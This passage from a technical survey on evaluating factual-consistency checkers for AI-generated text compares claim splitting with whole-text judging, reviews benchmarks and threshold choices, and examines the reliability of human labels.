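| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

AlignScore performed close to chance on the Wikipedia claims, and two of the splitters helped it a little. MiniCheck was much better on the same claims, but every splitter made it worse. On the longer ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck improved slightly with two of the three splitters. FActScore's splitter, which produced the most facts, gave the lowest accuracy with both MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

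Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Small facts are easier to judge, but each one adds another chance of a bad split or a bad search. Splitting is worthwhile if:

> A(parts) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

A is the verifier's accuracy on the parts or on the whole text, E is the combined error rate of splitting and searching for every part, and e is the error rate of a single search. Suppose E is 0.15 and e is 0.05. If a weak verifier is right on 70% of whole texts and 85% of small facts, splitting the text would raise its overall accuracy from 67% to 72%. If a strong verifier is right on 88% and 92%, splitting would lower its overall accuracy from 84% to 78%. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error rates, so the formula is a plausible explanation more than a tested one.

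They tested how the best number of parts depends on length by building texts of one to nine sentences and having GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five sentences, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best result never required more parts than there were sentences, whereas FActScore's facts are much smaller than a sentence. But the test only measured whether the verdict on the whole text was right, and smaller parts may still be better for locating an error.

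Hu and colleagues also looked at texts that the verifier judged correctly as a whole but misjudged after they were split. The splitters had left out important claims or the logical relations between them, produced vague or repetitive facts, or changed the meaning. FActScore's splitter mostly produced too many fragments, while VeriScore's more often left out context.

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the best size also depends on the verifier, and trains a small model to choose how finely to split. *MiniCheck* recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, because splitting multiplied costs by two to four.

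Splitting also works better if each part has its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumors from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had people mark the relevant passages in news articles. Qwen3-14B then judged each rumor as true or false.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumor and all the evidence | 0.564 |
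| Parts with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with human verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.627 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.596 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own passages | 0.549 |

Only the third setup was clearly better than using the whole rumor, and it relied on people for both the passages and the verdicts. When a larger set of claims was tested without human help, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

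### Splitting within a single prompt

A language model can also split a text into atomic facts and judge them in one call. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared this with judging the answer whole. The judges labelled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported, given the question and a gold reference. The test is therefore only indirectly relevant to checking a text against its source document.

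The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers per question. One answer was an exact copy of the gold reference. For TruthfulQA, the other answer was wrong, usually a common misconception. For ASQA, which has ambiguous questions, and QAMPARI, which has questions with many answers, the other answer contained only half of the correct answers and counted as partially supported. A third design split the gold reference instead and checked whether the answer covered each part. The table shows accuracy in percent.

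| Dataset | Judge | Split the answer | Judge it whole | Split the gold reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 |
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |
| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
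| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 |

Whole-text judging clearly beat splitting the answer on ASQA, and used 65 to 81 fewer tokens per call. But the difficult ASQA answers were incomplete rather than false. A judge that splits such an answer finds that the gold reference supports every part, but the list of parts does not show what is missing. Splitting the gold reference solves this, which suggests that splitting the source document could help find misleading omissions.

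TruthfulQA is closer to a consistency check, because its wrong answers contradict the gold reference. On this benchmark, judging an answer in parts was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than judging it whole. The difference was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was tested only with these two designs.

The ranking also depended on who set the labels. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as supported, because everything in them was correct. With these labels, splitting the answer was best for all three judges in the table (54 or 55 correct, against 52 or 53 for whole-text judging), and splitting the gold reference was worst (50 to 52). The differences are small, and the labels come from one person, who may already have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, the hand labels are closer to the definition of factual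 consistency, which doesn't require completeness.

### Location or context

The best argument for splitting a text into facts is that it shows where an error is. If a judge only labels a ten-page report inconsistent, an editor still has to find the problem. With a list of facts, the editor can also see the evidence for each verdict and overrule a bad one. Oukelmoun and colleagues add that when a long text gets a single verdict, the correct material can hide an isolated error. A whole-text judge can quote the passage it marks as wrong, but it leaves no record of which other statements it checked.

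Judging the whole text at once keeps words such as "then", "because" and "if", along with the sentences that explain them. It also avoids errors made when splitting the text into facts, and it can take far less computation. Checking 40 facts separately against a 4,200-word source means processing 168,000 words of source text, while a whole-text judge processes the source once. Searching for a relevant passage for each fact reduces the processing, but the search can miss evidence.

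A checker can use both methods, for example by asking a whole-text judge specifically about order, causes and important omissions, and splitting the text to check names, numbers and other details. Slightly larger units also help, such as TriQua's facts, which include their times and conditions. Splitting only the texts that the whole-text judge rejects would save money, but it would miss isolated errors in the texts that the judge accepts.

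## Testing metrics against human labels

Only a comparison with human verdicts can show whether a checker should split a text or judge it whole, or whether it works at all. Researchers usually run the comparison in five steps:

1. Collect texts from one or more generators (the models that wrote them), along with the source documents.
2. Have people label each fact, sentence or text as consistent or inconsistent.
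3. Divide the labelled examples into validation data and test data.
4. Use the validation data to choose a threshold, the score that a text needs in order to pass.
5. Apply the metric and its threshold to the test data, and compare the verdicts with the labels.

Most metrics return a number, so they need a threshold to separate passing texts from failing ones. Comparing whole sentences gave the bridge text a score of about 0.5, which passes with a threshold of 0.4 and fails with one of 0.6. Researchers often try many thresholds on the validation data and keep the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

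Choosing the threshold on the test data makes a metric look better than it is. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested a system that gives each claim to a cheap checker, then to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra if the first checker is unsure. Balanced accuracy was 75.8% when they set the threshold for "unsure" on the same 495 claims they used for scoring, and 74.1% when they set it on other claims.

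### Facts, texts and systems

A metric's results can match human judgments about single facts, about whole texts, or about which system is more accurate. A match on one of these doesn't guarantee a match on the others.

Suppose a system writes 100 facts, of which the evidence supports 70, and the metric makes ten errors in each direction:

| | Metric accepts | Metric rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 70 supported facts | 60 | 10 |
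| 30 unsupported facts | 10 | 20 |

Suppose a text contains 100 facts, 70 of them supported, and a metric labels 70 as supported. Its factual precision score of 0.7 is exactly right, but 20 of its labels could still be wrong if it accepts 10 unsupported facts and flags 10 supported ones. It would then miss a third of the unsupported facts, and a third of the facts it flags would actually be supported. The small errors reported for FActScore's overall scores can hide wrong labels in the same way.

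A metric can be accurate on individual facts but still inaccurate on whole texts. Under the strict rule, a metric that accepts 90% of supported facts would fail about 65% of fully consistent ten-fact texts, if its errors are independent.

A metric can rank systems correctly without being able to judge single texts. For example, a metric that gave 0.8 to every text from the better of two systems and 0.6 to every text from the worse one would rank the systems perfectly, but it couldn't tell either system's good texts from its bad ones. *TRUE* therefore recommends measuring performance on single examples instead of correlations between systems.

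### How verdict errors change a system's score

The errors in the example above cancel only because there are as many in one direction as in the other. For the general case, let p be a system's true factual precision, a the share of supported facts that the metric accepts, and b the share of unsupported facts that it rejects.

The facts that the metric accepts come from two groups. Supported facts make up a share p of the total, and the metric accepts a share a of them. Unsupported facts make up 1 − p, and the metric wrongly accepts a share 1 − b of them. Adding the two gives:

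> measured precision = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The table applies this formula to two invented metrics. Metric A accepts 90% of supported facts and rejects 70% of unsupported ones. Metric B is stricter, accepting 70% of supported facts and rejecting 90% of unsupported ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%.

| True precision | Measured by metric A | Measured by metric B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 46% |
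| 75% | 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 84% | 64% |

Metric A overestimates the weak system's score and underestimates the strong one's. Its estimate is exact at 75%, where it wrongly accepts as many facts as it wrongly rejects. Metric B has the same balanced accuracy but underestimates all three systems' scores by 14 to 26 points.

Both metrics also shrink the difference between the weakest and the strongest system from 30 points to 18. In the formula, each extra point of true precision adds a + b − 1 points to the measured precision, which is 0.6 points here. Balanced accuracy is (a + b)/2, so this factor is always twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. A metric with a balanced accuracy of 80% therefore shows only 60% of the true difference between two systems.

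Someone who knows a and b can solve for the true precision:

> p = (measured precision − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

For metric A and a measured precision of 84%, this gives (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6, or 90%.

The correction works only if a and b are the same for the new system as for the texts used to measure them. If they differ, even the ranking of systems can be wrong. Suppose one system has a true precision of 80%, and metric A measures it at 78%. A second system has a true precision of 75% but stays closer to the wording of its sources, so the metric accepts 95% of its supported facts and rejects only 50% of its unsupported ones. Its measured precision is 84%, which ranks it above the first system despite its lower true precision.

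Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tried this correction on RAGTruth, a labelled collection of texts by six language models. They measured the error rates of a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on one language model's texts, then used those rates to correct MiniCheck's estimates for the other five. They also tried using the first language model's texts to choose a new threshold. The table shows how far off the estimated share of unsupported claims was on average, in percentage points.

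| Texts | No correction | Formula | Threshold that matches the true error rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula helped on only one of the four kinds of text. It did worst when the first system had the fewest errors, because there were too few unsupported claims to estimate b. In that case, the average error on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries was 65.6 points.

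Choosing the threshold so that the measured error rate matched the human one improved all four estimates. The usual choice, the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, made all four worse, probably because balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. When unsupported claims are rare, a threshold that catches a few more of them can score higher even if it also raises many false alarms, which inflate the measured error rate.

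### The first test sets

In 2021, Laban and colleagues introduced the SummaC benchmark for comparing metrics. It combines six datasets of news summaries and reduces their labels to "consistent" and "inconsistent". In SummEval, for example, annotators had rated summaries from 1 to 5, and SummaC labels a summary consistent only if every annotator gave it a 5.

The share of consistent summaries ranged from 6.6% to 90.6% across the six datasets, so the benchmark uses balanced accuracy, with a separate threshold for each dataset. An average over the six can still hide large differences between them. The best SummaC method scored 89.5% on one dataset and 62.7% on another.

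In 2022, *TRUE* extended the testing beyond news, with 11 datasets that also cover dialogue, paraphrases and claims checked against Wikipedia. Averaging the scores of two entailment metrics and one question-answering metric gave an AUC-ROC of 86.0%, compared with 81.5% for the best single metric. All three metrics were less accurate when the source was longer than about 200 tokens.

One of the 11 datasets, BEGIN, also shows how a test can be too easy. It contains chatbot replies based on Wikipedia passages, and the unsupported replies used noticeably different words from their sources. As a result, counting shared words gave an AUC-ROC of 86.4%, higher than any of the three leading metrics.

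*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the AggreFact benchmark, which combines nine datasets of news summaries and groups the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest systems predate the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the newest include BART and PEGASUS.

On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower for the newest group of summarization systems than for the oldest. QAFactEval fell from 80.3% to 61.6%, and the trained version of SummaC from 78.9% to 70.3%. Older systems made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, and produced about 70% of the labelled test summaries. Published gains therefore mostly reflected errors that newer systems no longer made. The BBC summaries did not show this decline, and QAFactEval scored higher on the newest group (65.9%)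 than on the oldest (60.5%).

Thresholds didn't transfer well either. Every metric needed a higher threshold for CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for BBC summaries. When Tang and colleagues used a single threshold for each metric, the trained version of SummaC fell from first to last among the five trained metrics on the newest CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

How well a metric catches one type of error in one dataset is a poor guide to how well it will catch the same type in another. QuestEval caught 62.8% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries whose only error was an intrinsic one in a noun phrase, but only 33.2% of such BBC summaries. ChatGPT with a simple prompt showed the opposite pattern, catching 56.3% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 83.2% of the BBC ones.

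### LLM-AggreFact and current results

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact in 2024, a benchmark that consists mostly of text written by large language models. It includes only the newest group of summaries from AggreFact and adds summaries of interviews and meetings, answers from chatbots and search engines, and human-written Wikipedia claims. It excludes datasets with artificially inserted errors. The main results in *MiniCheck* use a fixed threshold, usually 0.5, because people checking a new kind of text often have no labels for tuning one.

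RAGTruth later became the eleventh dataset, bringing the test data to 29,320 claims. The overall score is the unweighted average of the balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets. RAGTruth has 16,371 claims and WiCE, the Wikipedia set, has 358, so a WiCE claim has on average about 46 times as much influence on the overall score as a RAGTruth claim.

The top five checkers on the public leaderboard in November 2026 were decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) matched the best of them by combining two decision models with a general-purpose language model. The table compares some of these checkers with two from 2024. Its first column covers only the original ten datasets, so that the older results are comparable.

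| Checker | Original ten | All eleven | CNN and Daily Mail | WiCE | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters (2024) | 74.7 | – | 69.9 | 72.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 75.3 | – | 66.7 | 80.4 | 59.2 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 |
| Clef | 78.2 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 78.4 | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| GauntletScore | 78.7 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 |

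On the original ten datasets, the best score rose only about three points in two and a half years. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, no checker in the table does much better than guessing. Language models improved a lot over the same period, so the labels or the evidence may be limiting the scores there.

The differences among the top metrics are too small to matter. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which includes the averages of both nimble-v4-max and Clef. Without the CNN and Daily Mail set, where each "claim" is a whole summary, nimble-v4-max would be ahead of GauntletScore by 0.8 points. The labels have been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them.

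### Equal scores, different mistakes

Do Rosario and Atef compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development data, 45 from each dataset. Jev had a balanced accuracy of 73.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had 73.8%. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra.

Jev wrongly accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23.2%), and GPT-6 Astra wrongly accepted 28 (14.1%), but Jev wrongly rejected 25 fewer supported claims. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for keeping unsupported claims out of a published report, while someone who has to review every warning by hand might prefer Jev. The choice of average also changes which model scores higher, since Jev was right about seven more claims in total. Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

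Godbole and Jia found the same problem in five older checkers. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but with the two rates nearly swapped.

Such differences lead to very different estimates of a system's accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo and a small version of MiniCheck had about the same balanced accuracy on summaries of media interviews, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 points and MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. For whole summaries under the strict rule, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. A developer might therefore conclude from GPT-4 Turbo's results that the summarizers needed little further work, and the opposite from MiniCheck's. The direction of the error also varied with the data. On RAGTruth, the checkers overestimated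 the error rates.

Rankings were more reliable than the estimates. Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems and tested whether each checker matched the human labels on which system was significantly better, or on there being no clear difference. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the labels on about 26% of the pairs, and the larger MiniCheck model on about 20%. But no checker rated a system significantly better when the labels showed it was significantly worse. This is a limited test, because most of the systems were close in quality and no dataset had more than six.

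### Wording that misleads metrics

A metric can also agree with human labels for the wrong reasons. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier to predict the labels from surface features alone, such as word overlap. They called an example easy if the classifier confidently got it right and hard if it confidently got it wrong. They tested six metrics, including QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. All six did best on the easy examples and much worse on the hard ones.

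The design itself causes part of that drop, because the hard examples are those where surface features point to the wrong answer, and mislabelled examples would end up among them too. The second experiment is a more direct test, using inconsistent summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher, but its score shouldn't change when GPT-4 only rewords the original. QuestEval's scores barely changed after the corrections. MiniCheck gave lower scores to some harmless rewordings that contained a negation, such as one that described a mistaken belief about the date as "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought".

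For most of the metrics, adding a random sentence from the source document raised an inconsistent summary's score at least as much as correcting the summary did. An average should rise when a text gains a supported sentence, so this partly repeats the known problem with padding. With less justification, scores also rose when Ramprasad and Wallace added the words "the document discusses", which state nothing. The average increase for SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and another trained metric was 0.10 to 0.15, about the same as after a real correction. In an extreme case, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" went from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold.

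GPT-4o-mini was hardly affected by these tricks, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source text. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim, so that the false claim was consistent with the article and the true one was not. GPT-4o-mini still gave the true claim the higher score in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported claim higher in 0.2% of cases. The effect is small and matters mostly for fiction, disputed subjects and recently changed facts.

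Godbole and Jia found that word overlap also affects language models used as checkers. When an unsupported claim in a summary or long answer shared many word pairs with its source, the checkers caught it only about half the time. They also tended to reject supported claims that used different words from the source, and both errors favor systems that copy the source's wording.

### A test with long sources

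In May 2026, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, listed seven properties that a good test set should have:

- errors that models made naturally, not errors that someone inserted or requested
- test labels that people have verified
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes, because developers often have to train on imperfect labels
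- both intrinsic and extrinsic errors
- texts from several language models
- texts from several subject areas

None of the 23 benchmarks the researchers reviewed had all seven, so they built one called TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied documents. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. About 35% of the answers are inconsistent, but this isn't a natural error rate because the researchers tried to find more errors by keeping only questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the gold reference.

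Annotators labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. An answer counted as inconsistent if even one sentence was contradicted or not mentioned. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the rest, the researchers removed the least accurate annotators and collected three votes per sentence. The extra votes were necessary because a trained annotator working alone was right about 77% of the time, while two who agreed were right 89% of the time.

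The table shows F1 scores for finding inconsistent answers. HaluEval is an older test set for which a model wrote wrong answers on request. The RAGTruth column covers only the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The last two columns split TRIVIA+ by source length.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ | Under 1,000 characters | Over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on labelled examples | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.725 | 0.504 |
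| SelfCheckGPT, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.508 |
| LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.621 |

The trained detector was almost perfect at finding errors that an LLM had made on request, but much worse at finding natural ones. A high score on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector is useful. The simple LLM judge was the best of the three on TRIVIA+, and its score fell least on long sources. Some of the drop with length could come from differences in how common errors are in each group, which also affect F1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so newer judges may do considerably better.

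Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of using a language model's labels in place of human ones. A language-model judge with three examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.692 against the human labels, but 0.929 against labels from the same kind of judge without the examples. The two judges mostly made the same mistakes, and in the second comparison those mistakes counted as correct.

### Checking a metric on new data

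Anyone planning to use a metric on a new kind of text should first have people label a sample of it. The sample needs enough unsupported claims to estimate what share of them the metric catches. If a metric catches 70% of 100 such claims, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, but with 20 claims it is about 20 points. When only one claim in ten is unsupported, finding 100 means labeling about 1,000 claims.

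The sample should come from the same domain as the texts to be checked, since a checker can average well over 11 datasets and still score 60% on one of them. It should also include sources of realistic length and some claims that draw on distant parts of a source. When Godbole and Jia made a checker read long documents in chunks of 500 tokens, it accepted about 6% fewer claims. The new rejections were most common when no single chunk contained all the word pairs that a claim shared with the document.

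The proportion of a metric's rejections that are correct depends on how many of the claims are unsupported. If a metric accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 70% of unsupported ones, 82% of its rejections are correct when 40% of the claims are unsupported. When only 5% are unsupported, 27% of its rejections are correct, and a reviewer will spend most of the time on false alarms. Evaluations therefore need to report the rates for supported and unsupported claims separately, as in the audit of 300 claims by Amatya and colleagues, where VeriScore's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances.

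The right threshold depends on the purpose. For estimating a system's error rate, the threshold should make the measured rate match the rate human labellers found in the sample. For keeping errors out of published text, it should be strict enough to catch most unsupported claims, even if it also raises more false alarms. Either threshold should then be checked on a second labelled sample.

Finally, the sample should include output from every generator that the metric will be used to compare. On summaries of recent news, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate by 7.3 points for small generators and 0.8 points for larger ones, which biased the comparison against the small ones. A new version of a generator may make different kinds of errors, so it needs a new sample.

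## How reliable the human labels are

A test against human labels counts every disagreement as the metric's mistake, even when the annotator overlooked something. Since 2025, several groups have rechecked such labels and found many that were wrong, as well as texts for which no single label is right.

### Mistakes and ambiguity

Checking a text against a long source document is tedious, and an error can be as small as one digit. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, give the example of a sentence in a meeting summary that had the human label "faithful" although it refers to Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, the number in the source. Another accepted summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but in the article they were six games from the title.

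People also disagree about where an error is. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two annotators marked the words they considered wrong in the same texts, and the F1 between their marks never exceeded 0.34. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical texts, reports that first-pass annotators missed both major and minor errors that reviewers later confirmed, and that disagreement may remain even after review.

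Annotators can disagree without either making a mistake. For the bridge story, accepting "Work began in July" is a mistake because the source document gives June. "The flood forced a pause in the work" is harder to judge because the source mentions the flood and the pause in one sentence but doesn't state that one caused the other. One annotator may accept the obvious inference while another insists on what is written, and both can be right if the guidelines don't cover the case.

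Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, propose a separate label for such cases. They call a summary ambiguous if the source document allows more than one correct reading of it and those readings lead to opposite verdicts. In one of their examples, the source reports that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in". In another, the source describes a "converted trawler", and the summary calls it a "fishing boat".

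Professional linguists looked for ambiguity in 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts made the final decisions, labelling 131 sentences (17%) as ambiguous. Automatic checkers agreed better with the human labels when these sentences were removed. Removing any set of difficult sentences would probably have a similar effect, so the better agreement alone doesn't prove that the ambiguous sentences had no right answer.

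Language models can't yet identify ambiguous sentences reliably. Llama 3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 59.3% when it was given a list of ambiguity types, and 71.4% when it was also given a debate between copies of itself that had started from opposite verdicts.

### Rechecking suspect labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used language models to choose which labels to check, because rereading every example in a large benchmark would take too long. They took 1,749 claims, about half of them supported, from 14 datasets, 11 of which came from LLM-AggreFact.

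1. Four language models judged each claim. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three LLM judges examined the reasoning behind these verdicts. One checked whether it covered the whole claim, one whether it led to the verdict, and one whether each step was sound. Only 344 claims passed all three checks.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each remaining claim along with the model's reasoning. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

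If both authors found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they treated the original label as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, they attributed the error to the model. They classed everything else as ambiguous. Each claim took about four minutes. The pairs initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, so the authors reviewed many of the disagreements again.

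In the end, they found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous claims and 68 model errors. The models were therefore clearly wrong in only a fifth of the cases that reached a person. The ambiguous claims had several causes:

| Source of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The claim has a person's full name, but the document has only part of it. |
| Language | 29.6% | A key word or phrase has more than one meaning. |
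| Background knowledge | 20.1% | The claim depends on knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United. |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000. |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous claims in a set called GrayFacts and the rest, with the wrong labels corrected, in a set called ClearFacts. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, with each verifier's rank among nine in brackets. The two R1-distilled models were trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

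| Verifier | Before the corrections | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth. It is only half a point behind fourth place, but o1, which had been slightly behind MiniCheck, is now more than 4 points ahead of it.

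Language models score far below chance on GrayFacts because of how its claims were selected. A claim could enter the set only if a language model had disagreed with its label and given good reasons, and other language models will often disagree with the same labels. MiniCheck, a specialized classifier, is less affected.

The corrections may also help explain why checkers do so badly on ExpertQA, where even the best had a balanced accuracy of about 60% in late 2026. Only 29 of the sample's 50 unsupported ExpertQA claims remained in ClearFacts, and MiniCheck's macro F1 on the cleaned ExpertQA claims was 78.8. But the labels were not the only problem, since Seo and colleagues had already removed claims that made no sense on their own, which were common in ExpertQA.

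Wrong and ambiguous labels together made up about 16% of the sample. The researchers warn against applying this figure to the original datasets because they had first filtered and balanced the claims, and had people check only the suspect ones.

### Errors in summaries labelled consistent

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rechecked summaries from an older dataset in which annotators had explained inconsistencies in their own words. Only a quarter of these explanations were usable as written. Others combined several errors, were vague or left errors out. The researchers rewrote the explanations as a list with one description per error. They also told a language model to suggest further errors, missing as few as possible, and checked every suggestion themselves.

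This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the older dataset had labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. The researchers also dropped 181 summaries from the whole collection because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real. Only 284 of the 500 were still labelled consistent in the final data.

These corrections mostly went in the opposite direction from those in ClearFacts. There, the number of unsupported claims fell from about 870 to 693 while the number of supported ones rose slightly, so most of the wrong labels were on claims that had been wrongly marked as unsupported. The search method probably explains much of the difference, because a model told to find as many errors as possible will mainly expose labels that were too lenient. So neither study can show whether annotators are too strict or too lenient overall.

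The corrected data, called FINAL, also tests how well language models locate errors. Each model lists the inconsistencies in a summary, and GPT-4o matches its list to the human one. The table shows the average F1 of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Instructions to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| List the errors directly | 0.46 |
| Reason step by step, then list the errors | 0.60 |
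| Split the summary into atomic facts and check each one | 0.55 |
| Decide whether the summary is consistent, and list errors only if it isn't | 0.54 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning had the best result, 0.67. All four models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better. Asking for an overall verdict first made the results worse because the models passed too many summaries that had errors. Having the models look for errors instead, and rejecting any summary with at least one, improved the overall verdicts too.

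The errors that models missed most often were details that are true but missing from the source, such as the correct name of an asteroid that the source leaves unnamed. To test whether the models' own knowledge was the cause, annotators replaced these true additions with similar but false ones, and the model then detected 88.1% of them. In the most common false alarms, models rejected statements that a reader could deduce from the source, or reported omissions as errors despite instructions to check only what the summary contained.

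### Whether annotators average

Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators who give one label to a whole summary don't apply the strict rule, and tend to accept a summary if most of it is right. They call this averaging bias.

Most of the datasets have no human labels for individual sentences, so the researchers used five small language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to classify each sentence as supported (1) or not (0). They then calculated the lowest and average sentence verdict for each summary. The lowest verdict is 0 if any sentence is unsupported, as the strict rule requires. If annotators follow that rule, their labels should correlate more strongly with the lowest verdict than with the average.

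This works only if the sentence verdicts are accurate. Suppose every summary has three sentences, each with a 90% chance of being supported, and the annotators apply the strict rule perfectly. With a perfect judge, the human labels correlate at 1.00 with the lowest verdict and 0.95 with the average. If the judge is wrong about 10% of sentences, both correlations are about 0.59. The lowest verdict loses its advantage because a single false alarm can change it, while the average moves only a little.

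Zhang and colleagues therefore worked out how accurate a judge has to be for each benchmark, and labelled 492 sentences by hand to measure the actual error rates. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge overall. The last column comes from a separate check of summaries that had a positive label but contained a sentence all five judges rejected.

| Benchmark | Lowest verdict | Average verdict | Judges for which the average did better | Rejected sentences that were really unsupported |
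|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact, other sources | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm (longer summaries) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

The last column is good evidence that some texts with positive labels contain errors, though a few of these "errors" are website text, such as an invitation to click for more news. The evidence for averaging is weaker.

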